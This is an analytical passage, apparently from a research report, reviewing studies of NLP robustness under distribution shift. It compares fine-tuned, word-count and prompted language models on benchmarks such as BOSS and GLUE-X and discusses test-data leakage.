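Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that earlier tests were too easy. One of their examples is SST and IMDb, the pair of film-review datasets that Hendrycks and colleagues used. Yuan's team measured the similarity between datasets by turning each text into a vector with a RoBERTa model trained to compare sentences, averaging the vectors within each dataset, and taking the cosine between the averages. SST and IMDb scored 84.62, where identical datasets would score 100. This was the third-highest score among the 21 pairs of sentiment datasets.

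Their own benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three test datasets. The training dataset has to be large and varied. For sentiment it is 30,000 Amazon reviews from 29 product categories, divided equally between negative, neutral and positive. The test datasets should come from different sources and have low similarity to the training data. Among the remaining candidates, Yuan and colleagues preferred those on which a fine-tuned T5-large lost the most accuracy. (Their tables name T5-large, but the text attributes some of the same scores to the smaller T5-base.)

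The table shows the sentiment candidates and the accuracy of the model trained on Amazon reviews.

| Test dataset | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy | In BOSS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (no shift) | 100 | 90.94 | Training set |
| DSC, product reviews | 86.02 | 95.63 | No |
| DynaSent, partly written to fool models | 57.30 | 47.38 | Yes |
| Yelp, business reviews | 49.22 | 89.25 | No |
| IMDb, film reviews | 36.67 | 92.69 | No |
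| SST, sentences from film reviews | 33.70 | 75.16 | Yes |
| SemEval, tweets | 24.74 | 49.90 | Yes |

Similarity doesn't predict difficulty well here. DynaSent is more similar to Amazon than Yelp or IMDb is, yet accuracy on DynaSent is about half that on the other two. The averaged vectors probably capture mostly topic. SST and IMDb are also highly similar, but the shift between them isn't easy for every model. The word2vec LSTM in the 2020 study lost 26 points going from IMDb to SST-2.

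Some of the differences in accuracy come from the labels. IMDb and DSC have only positive and negative reviews, while the other datasets also have a neutral class. Neutral Amazon reviews are those with three stars, which often mix praise and complaints, whereas a neutral tweet may just state a fact. A model that learned "neutral" from Amazon reviews will make mistakes on neutral tweets even if it handles the language of tweets well.

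How much a pretrained model seems to lose depends heavily on which test datasets are selected. The next table compares the average score on the three tests in BOSS with the average on the candidates left out. Both averages are calculated from the published scores, which are accuracies, or F1 for question answering.

| Task and training data | No shift | Tests in BOSS | Candidates left out |
|---|---|---|---|
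| Sentiment, Amazon | 90.9 | 57.5 | 92.5 |
| Toxicity, Civil Comments | 87.2 | 63.4 | 79.0 |
| Inference, MNLI | 89.4 | 45.5 | 76.0 |
| Question answering, SQuAD | 93.1 | 50.8 | 75.2 |

The average loss is about 36 points on the chosen tests and 9 on the others. Yuan and colleagues left out some candidates because they came from the same source as another dataset or were too similar to the training data, so the two groups differ in more than difficulty. Even so, a developer shouldn't rely on the chosen tests alone to predict the loss from an ordinary change of source.

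Half of the twelve tests in the table also don't measure natural shifts. People wrote ANLI, AdversarialQA and part of DynaSent to make a model give wrong answers. AdvCivil consists of online comments with added typing errors and distracting sentences, and GPT-3 generated the texts in ToxiGen and WANLI.

The other six tests use text that nobody wrote or edited to fool a model, and the losses are still large: 16 points on SST, 23 on tweets with implicit hate, 29 on NewsQA, 41 on SemEval tweets, 52 on contracts and 56 on SearchQA. The contracts in ContractNLI average about 1,700 words, compared with 20 for the premises in MNLI, so length may explain much of the loss on contracts. In an earlier comparison by Talmor and Berant, BERT did far better on SearchQA when it was trained on that dataset, which suggests that the SearchQA loss is a true failure to transfer.

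A larger model did not solve the problem. A fine-tuned T5 with 3 billion parameters reached 51% on both DynaSent and the tweets. It scored 10 points higher than the smaller T5 on ANLI but slightly lower on SST and SearchQA. Yuan and colleagues also tried five training methods meant to improve robustness, and none consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning. The best, which trains on slightly altered word vectors, raised accuracy on AdvCivil from 57.5% to 63.6% but lowered it on implicit hate from 63.8% to 62.2%.

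BOSS has no from-scratch baseline, so its results don't show whether an LSTM would lose more or less performance under shift than the pretrained models. Adding an LSTM now wouldn't give an entirely fair comparison, since the datasets were chosen partly because T5 failed on them. An LSTM that makes different mistakes would have an advantage.

### When a better in-distribution score doesn't help

Yuan and colleagues also examined how OOD scores change as a model gets better at its original task. They varied model size, training time, the number of labelled examples and the number of trainable weights, then plotted each model's OOD score against its in-distribution score. They found three common patterns.

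For sentiment, name recognition and most of the toxicity tests, in-distribution and OOD scores rise together along a roughly straight line, but the OOD score rises more slowly. For example, if the slope were 0.6, a 10-point gain on familiar text would bring a 6-point gain on unfamiliar text, widening the gap by 4 points. Miller and colleagues found the opposite on their new SQuAD test sets, where the slopes were above 1 and better systems had smaller gaps. Within the sentiment results, T5-small follows a shallow line, and the larger models follow a steeper one that starts at about 85% accuracy on Amazon.

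For question answering, the out-of-distribution score barely rises at first and then climbs quickly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts early and more general skills later. This fits Tu and colleagues' finding that models take longer to learn the unusual MNLI examples that contradict a shortcut.

For natural language inference, the OOD score follows a V shape, falling and then rising as models improve. The suggested reason is that moderately good models learn to rely on word overlap, while very good ones learn to ignore it. On ANLI, however, the whole V lies between about 28% and 38%, and guessing would score 33%. Yuan and colleagues also removed outliers by hand before fitting the lines, so the exact shapes should be treated with some caution.

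AdvCivil follows none of these patterns. There, models that did better on the original comments did steadily worse on the altered ones.

These patterns are a problem for any calculation of effective robustness, which compares models with a trend. If the trend is V-shaped, two models with the same OOD score can have very different in-distribution scores, and a straight line fitted to all the points would give the wrong baseline for both.

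### How people do on the same tests

A low score on unfamiliar text may mean the new test is harder or its labels are inconsistent. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) included a human comparison that helps check this. They fine-tuned 19 pretrained models on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, and scored them on 15 datasets from elsewhere. The human annotators saw instructions and a few examples from the original dataset, then labelled 1,000 texts from each new one.

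The models lost an average of 20% of their original scores, equivalent to a fall from 80 to 64. The loss ranged from 16% for ELECTRA-large to 23% for the smallest GPT-2. The table shows the scores of ELECTRA-large, the best model overall. Most scores are accuracies or averages of accuracy and F1, while STS-B and CoLA use correlations.

| Task | Model, no shift | Model, shifted | People, shifted |
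|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 97.25 | 94.67 | 92.36 |
| MNLI, inference | 89.29 | 76.94 | 84.13 |
| QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question | 93.65 | 80.44 | 81.10 |
| RTE, inference | 88.45 | 78.74 | 86.53 |
| MRPC, paraphrase in news | 92.60 | 69.96 | 79.31 |
| QQP, paraphrase in Quora questions | 89.84 | 77.24 | 78.46 |
| STS-B, sentence similarity | 88.06 | 81.14 | 80.28 |
| CoLA, grammatical acceptability | 74.33 | 37.85 | 58.98 |
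| Average | 89.18 | 74.62 | 80.14 |

People averaged 87.10 on the original tests and lost 7.0 points on the new ones, while ELECTRA-large lost 14.6. If the human loss is a fair measure of how much harder or less consistent the new tests are, those differences account for almost half of the model's loss.

Excluding grammatical acceptability shrinks the human lead from 5.5 points to 3.3. The new test for this task comes from high-school English exams, with the wrong multiple-choice answers filled in to make unacceptable sentences. One example is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." That mistake is at least partly about meaning, so the new test may require something that models didn't learn from CoLA.

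On sentiment, ELECTRA-large lost under 3 points and beat the human annotators. Like the BOSS candidates, this result suggests that ordinary reviews are no longer a difficult shift for a good pretrained model. The annotators did better than every model on five of the eight tasks. Their average is a little uncertain, because Yang and colleagues also give revised scores for three tasks that would raise it to 81.3.

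In GLUE-X, the choice of pretrained model mattered at least as much as size. T5-small, with 61 million parameters, lost 19% of its score, and BERT Large, with 335 million, lost 21%. But GLUE-X, like BOSS, tests only pretrained models, and some of its datasets are challenge sets, such as HANS in the RTE test.

### A fake-news classifier that learned the publisher

The clearest case of a simple model holding up better comes from a corpus on which published classifiers often score above 98%. It contains 21,417 genuine articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier can therefore separate the two classes just by recognising which articles come from Reuters.

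Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, measured how easy this is. A model that saw only each article's subject label got every article right, because the real and fake articles have no subject labels in common. Verma then discarded the labels, deleted the word "Reuters", and removed duplicates, which had put copies of 19% of the test articles in the training set. The F1 score of a logistic regression fell only from 99.4 to 98.1. It was still 92.6 after Verma also deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights.

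Among those words, the model had learned to treat "said" and the names of weekdays as evidence that an article is real, and "video", "featured" and "getty" (from photo credits) as evidence that it is fake. These words reflect the habits of different newsrooms and websites, which affect so much of the vocabulary that deleting words can't remove their influence.

Verma compared DistilBERT with a linear classifier on TF-IDF features (weighted counts of words and word pairs). Both models trained on the same articles, but DistilBERT's input also included punctuation. For the topic shift, the models trained on Reuters politics articles and three categories of fake articles, then were tested on Reuters world news and three other categories of fake articles. The table gives percentages.

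| Measure | Linear, no shift | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, no shift | DistilBERT, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 99.95 | 94.75 | 100.00 | 87.11 |
| AUROC | 99.95 | 98.72 | 100.00 | 96.54 |
| F1, default threshold | 99.05 | 80.67 | 99.93 | 25.92 |
| F1, best possible threshold | 99.18 | 88.87 | 99.97 | 80.23 |

DistilBERT loses 12.9 points of average precision, and the linear model loses 5.2. Average precision is calculated from a list of the articles sorted from most to least suspicious. For each fake article, one takes the share of articles up to and including that one that are fake, then averages those shares.

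Average precision depends on the proportion of fake articles, although Verma treats it as unaffected. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fake articles and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. If 46% of all articles are fake, as in the test without a shift, 98% of the flagged articles are fake. If 12% are fake, as in the test on new topics, 87% of the flagged articles are fake, even though the detector is equally good at telling fake articles from real ones. Some of both models' losses therefore come from fake articles being rarer. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion, because it compares one fake article with one real article at a time. It falls by 3.5 points for DistilBERT and 1.2 for the linear model, so DistilBERT still loses more.

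At the default threshold, DistilBERT marked about 77% of the genuine world-news articles as fake, while the linear model marked about 5%. Both figures follow from the published recall and balanced accuracy. A better threshold would prevent many of these errors, but choosing one requires labelled articles on the new topics.

Validating on held-out training articles, as developers typically do, would not have revealed the problem, because DistilBERT's F1 on them was 99.95, higher than the linear model's 99.28. A model's confidence may give no warning either. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa detector of machine-written text on ten kinds of text left out of its training data. The detector did much worse on these than on familiar text, yet 99.4% of its predictions put the probability of machine authorship at 5% or below, or at 95% or above.

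Verma concludes that the more powerful model fitted the publisher's style more closely. Nothing in the training data discouraged this, for the same reason as in the film festival example. But the genuine articles in the topic test still come from Reuters, so a model that had learned only the agency's general style should have recognised them. DistilBERT probably relied on something narrower, such as the way Reuters writes about politics, while words like "said" continued to work for the linear model.

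A change of date had almost no effect. When the models were trained on older articles and tested on newer ones, average precision was 99.99 for DistilBERT and 99.64 for the linear model. The publishers' habits hardly changed over the period, so a test on later articles alone would have made both models look reliable.

Neither model had learned to recognise false claims. Verma also tested them on LIAR, a set of short political statements rated by fact-checkers. DistilBERT had an AUROC of 56.9% and the linear model 56.2%, where chance is 50%. Both were less accurate than calling every statement true. LIAR's statements average 18 words and the news articles 415, so the change in length may explain some of the failure.

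The main comparison uses a single DistilBERT run, but Verma repeated it with five random seeds. Average precision on the new topics was 86.1 with a standard deviation of 5.7, and the best run reached 92.3, still below the linear model's 94.8. The result also depends on the choice of linear model, since logistic regression scored 90.2, below the best DistilBERT run. The study covers one corpus and one small transformer with untuned settings, and a larger pretrained model might behave differently.

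### Court decisions before and during a war

The word-count model's advantage is larger on Ukrainian court decisions, though it exists there even without a shift. In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) fine-tuned four versions of XLM-R, the multilingual relative of RoBERTa, two of which had extra pretraining on legal text. The task was to predict from the facts of a case whether a court granted a claim fully, partly or not at all. The decisions come from three periods, and the table uses the first (2008–2013) and the last (2022–2026, after Russia's full-scale invasion).

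The scores are F1 averaged over the three outcomes. The word-count model's results come from a companion study, *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), which reports a 27.9-point drop between the periods. The model's score under shift is inferred from that drop, and the target drops are new calculations.

| Model | Early → early | Early → late | Late → late | Source drop | Target drop |
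|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF word counts | 86.5 | 58.6 | 69.3 | 27.9 | 10.7 |
| XLM-R Base | 67.2 | 46.9 | 60.3 | 20.3 | 13.4 |
| XLM-R Large | 68.2 | 41.0 | 59.1 | 27.2 | 18.1 |
| Legal XLM-R Base | 49.1 | 37.9 | 56.3 | 11.2 | 18.4 |
| Legal XLM-R Large | 54.2 | 42.0 | 56.2 | 12.2 | 14.2 |

The word-count model is the least robust of the five by source drop but the most robust by target drop. The legal models are the most robust by source drop, but Legal XLM-R Base is the least robust by target drop. The late decisions are much harder for the word-count model even when it trains on them, which inflates its source drop. The legal models have small source drops mainly because they did badly on the early decisions.

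The lead over XLM-R Base in target drop is only 2.7 points, and Ovcharov's scores for the same model and period differ by up to 3 points between tables, so the two models may be equally robust. Their accuracy under shift differs much more clearly, by about 12 points.

The transformers' poor results probably have more to do with their input limit and tokenization than with pretraining in general. They accept at most 512 word pieces, and XLM-R breaks Ukrainian legal terms into three to five pieces each. The documents can be up to 10,000 characters long, so a transformer may process only the opening of a long one, while a word-count model has no such limit. A transformer with a longer input and a vocabulary better suited to Ukrainian might reverse the result.

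The direction of the shift also matters. XLM-R Base trained on late decisions scored 69.3 on early ones, 2 points higher than the version trained on early decisions. Ovcharov suggests that courts keep using old laws as they add new ones, so recent decisions contain most of what a model needs for older cases. The reverse isn't true, because no decision from 2013 mentions martial law.

### Unsafe and hateful text

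On Polish safety classification, the simple and pretrained models lose almost the same amount. In *Baszta*, average F1 over five categories of unsafe text falls from 86.8 to 46.2 for the word-count model and from 91.1 to 49.6 for HerBERT, a Polish BERT-type model, on an unfamiliar test. This test is closer to an adversarial test than to a natural shift, because its 520 prompts were designed to get past a filter. Most of them are also phrased as orders ("Write how…"), whereas most of the training texts are statements.

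HerBERT's remaining 3-point lead may be overstated, since the developers used the same 520 prompts to choose their model. In early runs, HerBERT scored 60.1 on these prompts with the best possible thresholds, while a Polish RoBERTa scored 28.2 and XLM-R scored 15.8. Those runs used different training data and thresholds from the word-count comparison. Still, the gaps between the models are so large that choosing a poor pretrained model could easily lower the score by more than pretraining raises it.

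In-distribution scores would also have been an unreliable guide for choosing a training method. Two common changes, giving rarer categories more weight and averaging the word vectors instead of using the special token at the start of the text, each raised the in-distribution score but lowered the score on the unfamiliar prompts.

Results on hate speech are more favourable to pretraining. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) trained classifiers on one collection of implicit hate speech and tested them on others, and larger pretrained models did better than smaller ones. However, it compared pretrained models only with each other.

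### Wrong labels are a different problem

In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) tested ten of the 2020 study's models on SST-2 and IMDb after flipping some of the training labels. The test reviews came from the same source as the training reviews, so the experiment measures tolerance of labelling errors and does not directly test robustness to distribution shift.

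In the paper's main table, flipping 30% of the labels lowers accuracy from 86.3% to 82.9% for LSTMs and from 94.3% to 80.4% for transformers. The transformer row reports the best transformer at each noise level, which is RoBERTa with no labels flipped and BERT Base with 30% flipped. In the detailed results, RoBERTa falls to 69.8% and BERT Large to 72.5% at 30% noise.

The results differ in another table in the appendix, which lists each model's maximum accuracy. With 30% of labels flipped, RoBERTa scores 88.7% and BERT Large 88.0%, both higher than the two LSTMs (81.7% and 82.9%). The paper doesn't explain why the tables differ, but mixing the two datasets may be the cause. The LSTMs lose less accuracy than the transformers in both tables, but they are more accurate than every transformer on noisy labels only in the other table.

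## Does prompting a large language model change the comparison?

A prompted large language model often beats a smaller fine-tuned transformer on unfamiliar text, but it usually scores lower on the dataset the smaller model was fine-tuned on. The advantage on unfamiliar text varies a lot between tests, and some of it may come from test data that was in the language model's pretraining data.

### What a model gains and loses by not training on the labels

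A prompt for sentiment analysis might ask "Is this review positive or negative?" and then give the review. The language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the prediction is the label word with the highest one:

ŷ = argmax_k P(word_k | instruction, examples, text).

Zero-shot prompting uses no labelled examples. In-context learning puts a few in the prompt. The model's weights stay the same in both cases.

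Fine-tuning can teach a model to rely on a misleading cue, as in the film festival example. A zero-shot model isn't trained on the labels, so it can't learn that the cue worked in that dataset. But it also can't learn anything useful from them, such as where the annotators drew the line between a neutral review and a mildly negative one.

### More than 350 question-answering models

Awadalla and colleagues compared over 350 question-answering models, ranging from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Some were fine-tuned on all of SQuAD and others on a small sample. For the prompted models, the prompt included zero, one or four SQuAD examples. The team scored every model on SQuAD and on 15 other datasets, with passages from sources including film plots, school textbooks and medical articles.

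The zero-shot and in-context models scored higher on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score, so they had positive effective robustness. Among the fine-tuned models, architecture and size had little effect on effective robustness. Training only a small part of the weights and using two methods designed to improve robustness also made no clear difference.

Models fine-tuned on SQuAD to write out the answer, as a prompted model does, were more robust than models fine-tuned the usual way, with an added layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. For GPT-type models fine-tuned to write out answers, effective robustness fell as the number of SQuAD examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

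The extra examples didn't necessarily make the models worse on unfamiliar questions, because effective robustness also falls when the SQuAD score rises and the other scores don't keep up. The best fine-tuned model and the best in-context model scored about the same on the 15 other datasets, but the fine-tuned model was more than 10 points better on SQuAD. A zero-shot model hasn't been trained on SQuAD or the other datasets, so its position above the trend partly reflects how closely the fine-tuned models fit SQuAD.

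On SearchQA's trivia questions, most prompted models had no extra robustness, except GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT. In the in-context tests, Awadalla and colleagues cut each test passage to 200 tokens, which may have removed some answers from long passages and lowered the scores.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models on BOSS

Prompting has a clearer advantage on the BOSS benchmark, which deliberately uses difficult shifts. The table compares a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter T5 with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series, prompted with examples from the source dataset. The scores come from the first version of the paper by Yuan and colleagues, published in June 2023. The shifted scores are averages over the three test datasets for each task, calculated for this report.

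| Task and source | T5, source | T5, shifted | Prompted, source | Prompted, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Amazon | 90.6 | 58.7 | 84.6 | 73.7 |
| Toxicity, Civil Comments | 86.3 | 64.8 | 78.2 | 68.3 |
| Inference, MNLI | 90.6 | 51.9 | 71.2 | 53.2 |
| Question answering, SQuAD | 94.4 | 52.9 | 82.3 | 60.6 |

T5 scores 6 to 19 points higher than the prompted model on every source dataset, but 1 to 15 points lower on every shifted average. Half of the shifted test sets, however, contain adversarial or generated text. On the six natural ones, the prompted model averages 64.6 and T5 averages 55.7. That lead comes only from SearchQA (35 points), tweets (18) and contracts (11). The two models are within about 3 points on film-review sentences and implicit hate, and T5 is 12 points better on NewsQA.

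Two of those three leads call for some caution. SearchQA's questions come from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, so a large model may be able to answer some of them without the passage. On the contracts, T5 scores 44.6%, while an untrained copy of T5 and a related model called T0 both score 46.29%, probably because each gives the same label to every pair. Fine-tuning T5 on MNLI therefore didn't measurably help on the contracts, and its score there is easy to beat.

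Prompting a weak model doesn't bring the same benefit. LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, given examples in its prompt, averaged 52.3% on the shifted sentiment tests and 30.3% on the shifted inference tests, both lower than T5's scores.

Yuan and colleagues also took the prompt's examples from the target dataset when it had a suitable training set. The score with target examples minus the score with source examples gives a rough target drop. Over eight test sets, this drop averages −0.9 points for text-davinci-003 and 1.4 for the related model gpt-3.5-turbo. For example, with Amazon reviews as its examples, text-davinci-003 scores 84.6% on Amazon reviews and 68.9% on tweets. With tweets as its examples, it scores only 65.1% on tweets, so the Amazon examples don't explain why it does badly there. These target drops may be small partly because a few examples teach the model little about either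 dataset.

The examples in a prompt can matter more when the model has to rely on them. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes a test in which the label names had nothing to do with sentiment, so the models had to work out what the labels meant from 32 examples. When the examples came from a different film-review dataset instead of SST-2, the smallest model's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 80% to 44%, while the largest model's fell only from 93% to 92%. This is a mild shift, because both datasets contain reviews from the same website. Each score is based on only 100 reviews.

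### Newer models on inference and paraphrase

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) compares fine-tuned RoBERTa models with eight large language models on natural language inference. The table shows accuracy for some of these models. All except RoBERTa were tested zero-shot. RoBERTa Base was fine-tuned separately for MNLI and RTE, while RoBERTa's ANLI score comes from a RoBERTa Large model trained on ANLI and three other datasets.

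| Model | MNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 70.8 | 56.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 87.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 91.3 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 80.1 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 88.5 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8 | 88.8 | 77.9 |

RoBERTa is trained on labels from every dataset here, so it is not tested on a new source. It would do worse if a developer had labels only from SNLI. In Desai and Durrett's experiment, RoBERTa Base trained on SNLI scored 78.8% on MNLI. Without task-specific training, Qwen, OLMo and GPT-4o score higher than that, while DeepSeek and Grok score lower.

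The most capable models are not the best on MNLI. Grok scores 16 points below RoBERTa there but 22 points above it on the adversarial ANLI. OLMo 3 7B beats GPT-4o by 7 points on MNLI but trails it by 20 on ANLI. This may be because OLMo was trained on labelled MNLI examples, as T5 was, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

On paraphrase, prompted models also do worse than fine-tuned ones on familiar data and better on difficult data. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, put eight labelled examples in each prompt. With Quora examples, GPT-4o scored 84% on Quora and 65% on PAWS. The fine-tuned RoBERTa Base tested by Tu and colleagues scored 91.5% on Quora and 42.6% on PAWS. With SNLI examples, GPT-4o scored 91% on SNLI and 88% on HANS. RoBERTa, trained on MNLI, scored 74% on HANS. HANS and PAWS are adversarial tests, so these results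 don't measure how much accuracy GPT-4o would lose if the text merely came from a different source.

Honda and Oka also had the models give a reason for each possible label before choosing one. This raised GPT-4o's score on PAWS from 65% to 71% but lowered its score on Quora from 84% to 79%.

Some recent work suggests that prompted models become more stable as they master a task. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 24 versions of each input, varying features such as wording, examples and spacing. On IMDb, the models were 95 to 97% accurate and gave the same answer to all 24 versions for 81 to 94% of reviews. If a model with 96% accuracy made its errors independently, it would be right on all 24 versions for only 0.96²⁴ ≈ 38% of reviews. Across six datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency.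 However, the test did not change the source of the text, so a model could pass it and still do badly on another kind of review.

### What labelled data still adds

Without a distribution shift, models trained on the task's own labels usually still outperform prompted ones. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested Jev on 46 test sets from recent papers. Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer. With no labelled examples, it matched or beat the original paper's method on 12 of the 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had been trained on the paper's own labels.

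Šuppa and Kopčan most often attribute the shortfall to labelling rules that a label's name doesn't convey. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups, even if the posts didn't call for violence. Jev applied the label according to its literal meaning and gave it to 85 posts, whereas the annotators gave it to 150. Stating such rules in the prompt raised scores by an average of 2.5 points, so the rules explain some of the gap, but perhaps not most of it.

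With 500 labelled examples, fine-tuned encoders such as RoBERTa closed a median of 59% of the gap between Jev and the papers' methods. A fine-tuned Qwen model with 27 billion parameters closed 97%. A developer can fine-tune a large model as well as prompt it, so the choice between prompting and fine-tuning is separate from the choice of model size.

Results in other languages are mixed. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-type model on sentiment but did worse on genre and topic, where the labels follow detailed guidelines. But *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) found that fine-tuned Turkish BERT models did best on sentiment too.

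If a model mainly learns a dataset's own rules from its labels, the value of those labels under shift depends on whether the new dataset follows the same rules. The Amazon and tweet datasets use the label "neutral" differently, which may be one reason T5 does better than a prompted model on Amazon reviews but much worse on tweets.

### What is out-of-distribution for a model trained on the web?

The usual definition of out-of-distribution text depends on labelled training data, which a zero-shot model doesn't have. A stricter definition would require the text to be unlike anything in the pretraining corpus, but few public datasets would meet it, and companies often don't publish their corpora. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of their test sets are new to the language models.

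The pretraining corpus might include other reviews of the film discussed in an IMDb test review, the test review without its label, or the complete labelled dataset. Other reviews of the film may give the model useful knowledge that it would also have in real use, whereas the labelled dataset could let it recall the answer. *Poodle* (2025) reports 93.7% accuracy on IMDb for a prompted model and notes that the model may have already seen the data.

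The effect of a leak on the score is easy to estimate. If a share q of the test items has leaked, and the model gets a share m of those right and a share a of the others, then

score = a + q(m − a).

Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, found signs of leakage for 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. If a model that would otherwise score 80% gets every leaked question right, its score rises by 2.8 points. Reddy estimates gains of 3 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject.

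A leak that small couldn't explain the largest gaps on BOSS. If text-davinci-003 would have matched T5's 58.7% on shifted sentiment without leakage, it must have memorized the answers to at least 36% of the test items to reach 73.7%. This is possible, because a public dataset can enter a corpus as a single file.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for such overlap in the public pretraining text of an earlier OLMo model. They found about 71% of the premises from the first two rounds of ANLI and 21% of MNLI premises, but only 1 to 4% of the long hypotheses in either dataset. The corpus therefore contains many of the Wikipedia passages that ANLI uses, but few of the complete test items. This search can't detect paraphrased copies, and it doesn't cover the private corpora of other models.

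Another possible check is to compare scores on leaked and unleaked items, but the two groups may differ in difficulty. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) even reports that models did worse on questions they had memorised than on others.

### Questions written after training

A test set written after a model's training data ends can't have leaked into that data. But newer questions may be harder or depend on newer facts, and the results so far are inconsistent. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models scored lower on medical cases published after their training cutoff than on the full dataset. The largest drop was 3.99%, but this comparison may understate the difference between older and newer cases because the full dataset includes both. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent decline on newer exams.

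Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, asked models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters about the news without giving them a passage to read. Ordinary instruction-tuned models correctly answered 6.3% of questions from 2023 and 5.2% of those from late 2025, after their cutoff. Both scores are so low that we can conclude little from the difference, and the test measures knowledge of events rather than reading comprehension.

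The form of the question can determine whether scores drop after a model's training cutoff. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) tested models on two kinds of question made from maths and physics papers. Models generally did worse at filling in words missing from the abstracts of papers published after their cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three of the models. On problems that another language model had written from the papers' theorems, accuracy was on average 2.2 points higher after the cutoff. A steady score over time therefore doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the source material, because rewriting can hide the match between a question and memorized text.

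Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used new text to study why models can often label an inference pair correctly even after all its nouns have been deleted. Without the nouns, fine-tuned RoBERTa keeps 72% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI and still labels about 73% of the pairs correctly. The language models that answer without reasoning first keep 36 to 70% of theirs on MNLI but only 14 to 29% on ANLI. They might have memorized the MNLI pairs, or the remaining words, such as negations, might be enough to predict the label.

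To separate these explanations, the researchers built 368 new pairs, most of them from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some followed MNLI's style and others avoided its best-known cues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others, although none could have seen the pairs in training. When they removed function words such as "not" instead, the advantage reversed. Language models can thus use some of the same shortcuts as a fine-tuned classifier without being fine-tuned on the dataset.
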